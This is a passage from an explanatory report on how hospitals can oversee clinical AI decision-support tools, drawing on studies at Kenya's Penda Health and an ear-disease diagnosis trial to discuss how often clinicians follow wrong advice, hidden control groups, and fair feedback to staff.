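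Conversely, if an AI predicts that a patient won't recover and the doctors give up treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still appear to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that when doctors trust an AI, they more often follow up the patients it rates as high-risk, which biases the usual accuracy measures. So a hospital can't replace the lost disagreements simply by tracking the AI's accuracy.

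### How often people follow wrong advice

Evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network where the randomised trial described earlier took place. In 2024, its clinicians could press a button to get advice on their notes from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September.

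The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. They considered the danger major in 37 cases and minor in 78. In 67 of the 115, the harmful advice reached the clinician's final notes, fully in 25 and partly in 42. An overseer who looked only at cases where the clinician had ignored the AI would have seen only the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed by the advice.

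Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The gap is probably smaller. The 22% appears to be the 118 cases in which the AI helped to reduce a risk, divided by the 547 in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk, but the AI did not give helpful advice in all 547. In another 362 cases, it gave helpful advice and the clinician did not act on it. Clinicians therefore acted on helpful advice in 118 of 480 cases, or about 25%.

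The 58% may also overstate how often the AI misled clinicians. When the team audited the cases flagged as major, many were judgement calls. In most, the AI had failed to object to something the clinician had already written, such as a wrong treatment. The AI and the clinician shared these errors from the start, so a silent run would have missed them too. The review also had no comparison group working without the AI, so it can't show how many errors the tool added or prevented overall.

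*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) separates the two decisions more clearly. In this study, 13 ear, nose and throat doctors diagnosed 100 ear images, then diagnosed the same images three months later with the AI's answer in view. The AI got the main diagnosis right for 95 of the 100 images.

The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. In 395 of these, they gave the AI's answer the second time, and 379 of those answers were correct. Overall, the doctors corrected 384 errors on the second reading and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the doctor had first agreed with the AI, so the AI probably didn't cause the error, since people's answers change over three months anyway.

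The published counts also show how well the doctors distinguished good advice from bad. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer about 85% of the time if it was correct, and in 16 cases, between a quarter and a third, if it was wrong. The doctors were far more discriminating than the Kenyan figures suggest, but at least a quarter of the AI errors that showed up as disagreements in the first reading had become agreements by the second.

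These results may not carry over to a clinic. The team left out images on which two experts disagreed, so the hardest cases were missing. Every doctor also worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement could come from practice or memory.

### The hidden group at Penda Health

In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of its tool that ran automatically as clinicians filled in the record. It used the same three colours as the tool in the trial: green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics over the next eleven weeks.

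Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the others. The analysis included 57 clinicians with access and 49 without.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on any part of the visit was red. If a clinician fixed the problem, the AI checked the notes again and its response usually changed to yellow or green. In the hidden group, the rate shows how often visits ended with a red response that nobody saw.

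At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference, even though Penda's own reviewers thought most of them were good. Some clinicians ignored the alerts, and others got them too late because the software was slow. Without the hidden group, Penda might have assumed that the alerts had already prevented many more red endings.

Penda made the tool faster during the first month. From March, experienced colleagues coached the clinicians, and managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% in the group with access and stayed at about 40% in the hidden group. Because the software and the coaching both changed, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

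A lower rate shows that clinicians acted more in line with the AI's judgement, which isn't the same as giving better care. To assess the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. From March onwards, clinicians with access to the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions had been only 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how many patients still felt unwell after about a week, and the later Kenyan randomised trial also found no clear benefit to patients' health.

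The ratings also provide a rough audit of agreements. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the AI's last response.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red alerts were useful to Penda for finding errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not errors in ordering tests. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits even when the AI flagged no problem. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, so these error rates are approximate.

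OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the tool, funded the study. Its employees helped with the analysis and writing, and the company selected the physicians who rated the visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company consulted on the tool's further development. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which gives some protection against bias. However, the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and the raters could judge only what was in the notes.

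### Keeping some decisions independent

A hidden group like Penda's gives the overseer a continuing supply of decisions made without the AI, but the patients whose clinicians lack it bear the risk. Staff filed five safety reports about the hidden group, and in three of them the AI had logged red alerts that might have prevented the mistake. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. Showing the alerts doesn't always prevent harm either. An infant in the group whose clinicians were shown alerts also died after several red ones, which the clinician may not have seen.

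Clinicians who can't see the AI can also learn from colleagues who can. One clinician with access thought better note-taking had spread to those without access. Hiding the AI from whole clinics would reduce this spread, but clinics serve different patients, and the quality of someone's care would then depend on where they live.

Another option is to withhold the AI's output from a random share of cases. In the invented hospital, withholding it from 5% of 10,000 prescriptions would produce about 95 disagreements, of which about 20 would contain an AI error. If live use prevents 250 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, as in the table above, withholding would allow about 12 of them to occur. The software should indicate when it is withholding output, because a doctor might otherwise take silence as approval.

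Chislett and colleagues discuss the ethics of this design, which they propose as a way to collect clean data for retraining a model. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers are rarely typical of patients overall. A random sample avoids that bias, but asking for consent would bring it back because some patients would refuse.

Whether the output can acceptably be withheld without consent depends mostly on how soon a patient could come to harm. Chislett and colleagues think withholding it could be justified for a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, because family doctors have time and plenty of other information. They reject withholding it for a model that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes, because those patients are too vulnerable to give proper consent and a missed warning could kill them.

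If doctors record their own decision before seeing the AI's, every patient still gets the AI's help and every case yields a comparison. But this takes time and may make decisions worse. An extra 30 seconds per prescription adds up to 83 hours over 10,000 prescriptions. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% without it. The overall difference between seeing it first and second could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did 8.9% better.

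Patients may prefer the doctor to form an independent view before looking at the AI's. In the experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of AI in diagnosis disappeared when the physician did this.

Even when people decide before seeing the AI's output, their decisions become less independent of it over time, because they learn what the AI will flag. At Penda, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the output, and stayed at 45–50% among those for whom it was hidden. This is good for patients if the AI is right, but clinicians can also learn its mistakes. Withholding the output at random doesn't solve this, since the same clinicians have seen it in other cases.

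For most work, having the human decide first is the best default, because it covers every case and denies nobody the AI's help. The hospital should make sure that staff don't enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, which it can check by comparing their first answers with their decisions in the silent run. A separate hidden group is worthwhile mainly when the hospital doesn't yet know whether the AI helps. If an agent completes tasks alone, there is no human decision to record, so the organisation has to pay someone to do a random sample of the tasks from scratch.

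### Staff whose errors come to light

Penda's coaching shows that feedback can change how people work, but not everyone responds to it. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking, and most improved. But among those who left the most visits in red, their rate of doing so got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians were disengaged. A public league table would probably not have helped them.

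Ranking people by how often they disagree with an AI is also unfair when the AI is often wrong. Physician raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended in red for diagnosis. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If managers reward a low disagreement rate, the easiest way to achieve it is to do whatever the AI proposes, which removes the disagreements that would have exposed the AI's errors.

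Feedback to individuals should therefore use adjudicated errors, but even these can mislead. A doctor who is wrong in 10% of cases could easily make anywhere from two to eight errors in 50 reviewed cases, so ranking doctors on such small samples mostly reflects luck. Some doctors also see sicker patients. It is fairer to discuss the cases privately, let the doctor explain what the record left out, and tell staff about the AI's errors as well as their own.

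Managers will still have to act on some findings, such as a doctor repeatedly prescribing a drug to patients with a recorded allergy to it. These should go through the hospital's normal safety process, with a fresh review of the cases by someone who knows the doctor's side. The AI's disagreement is a reason to start this review, but should never be used as evidence against the doctor.
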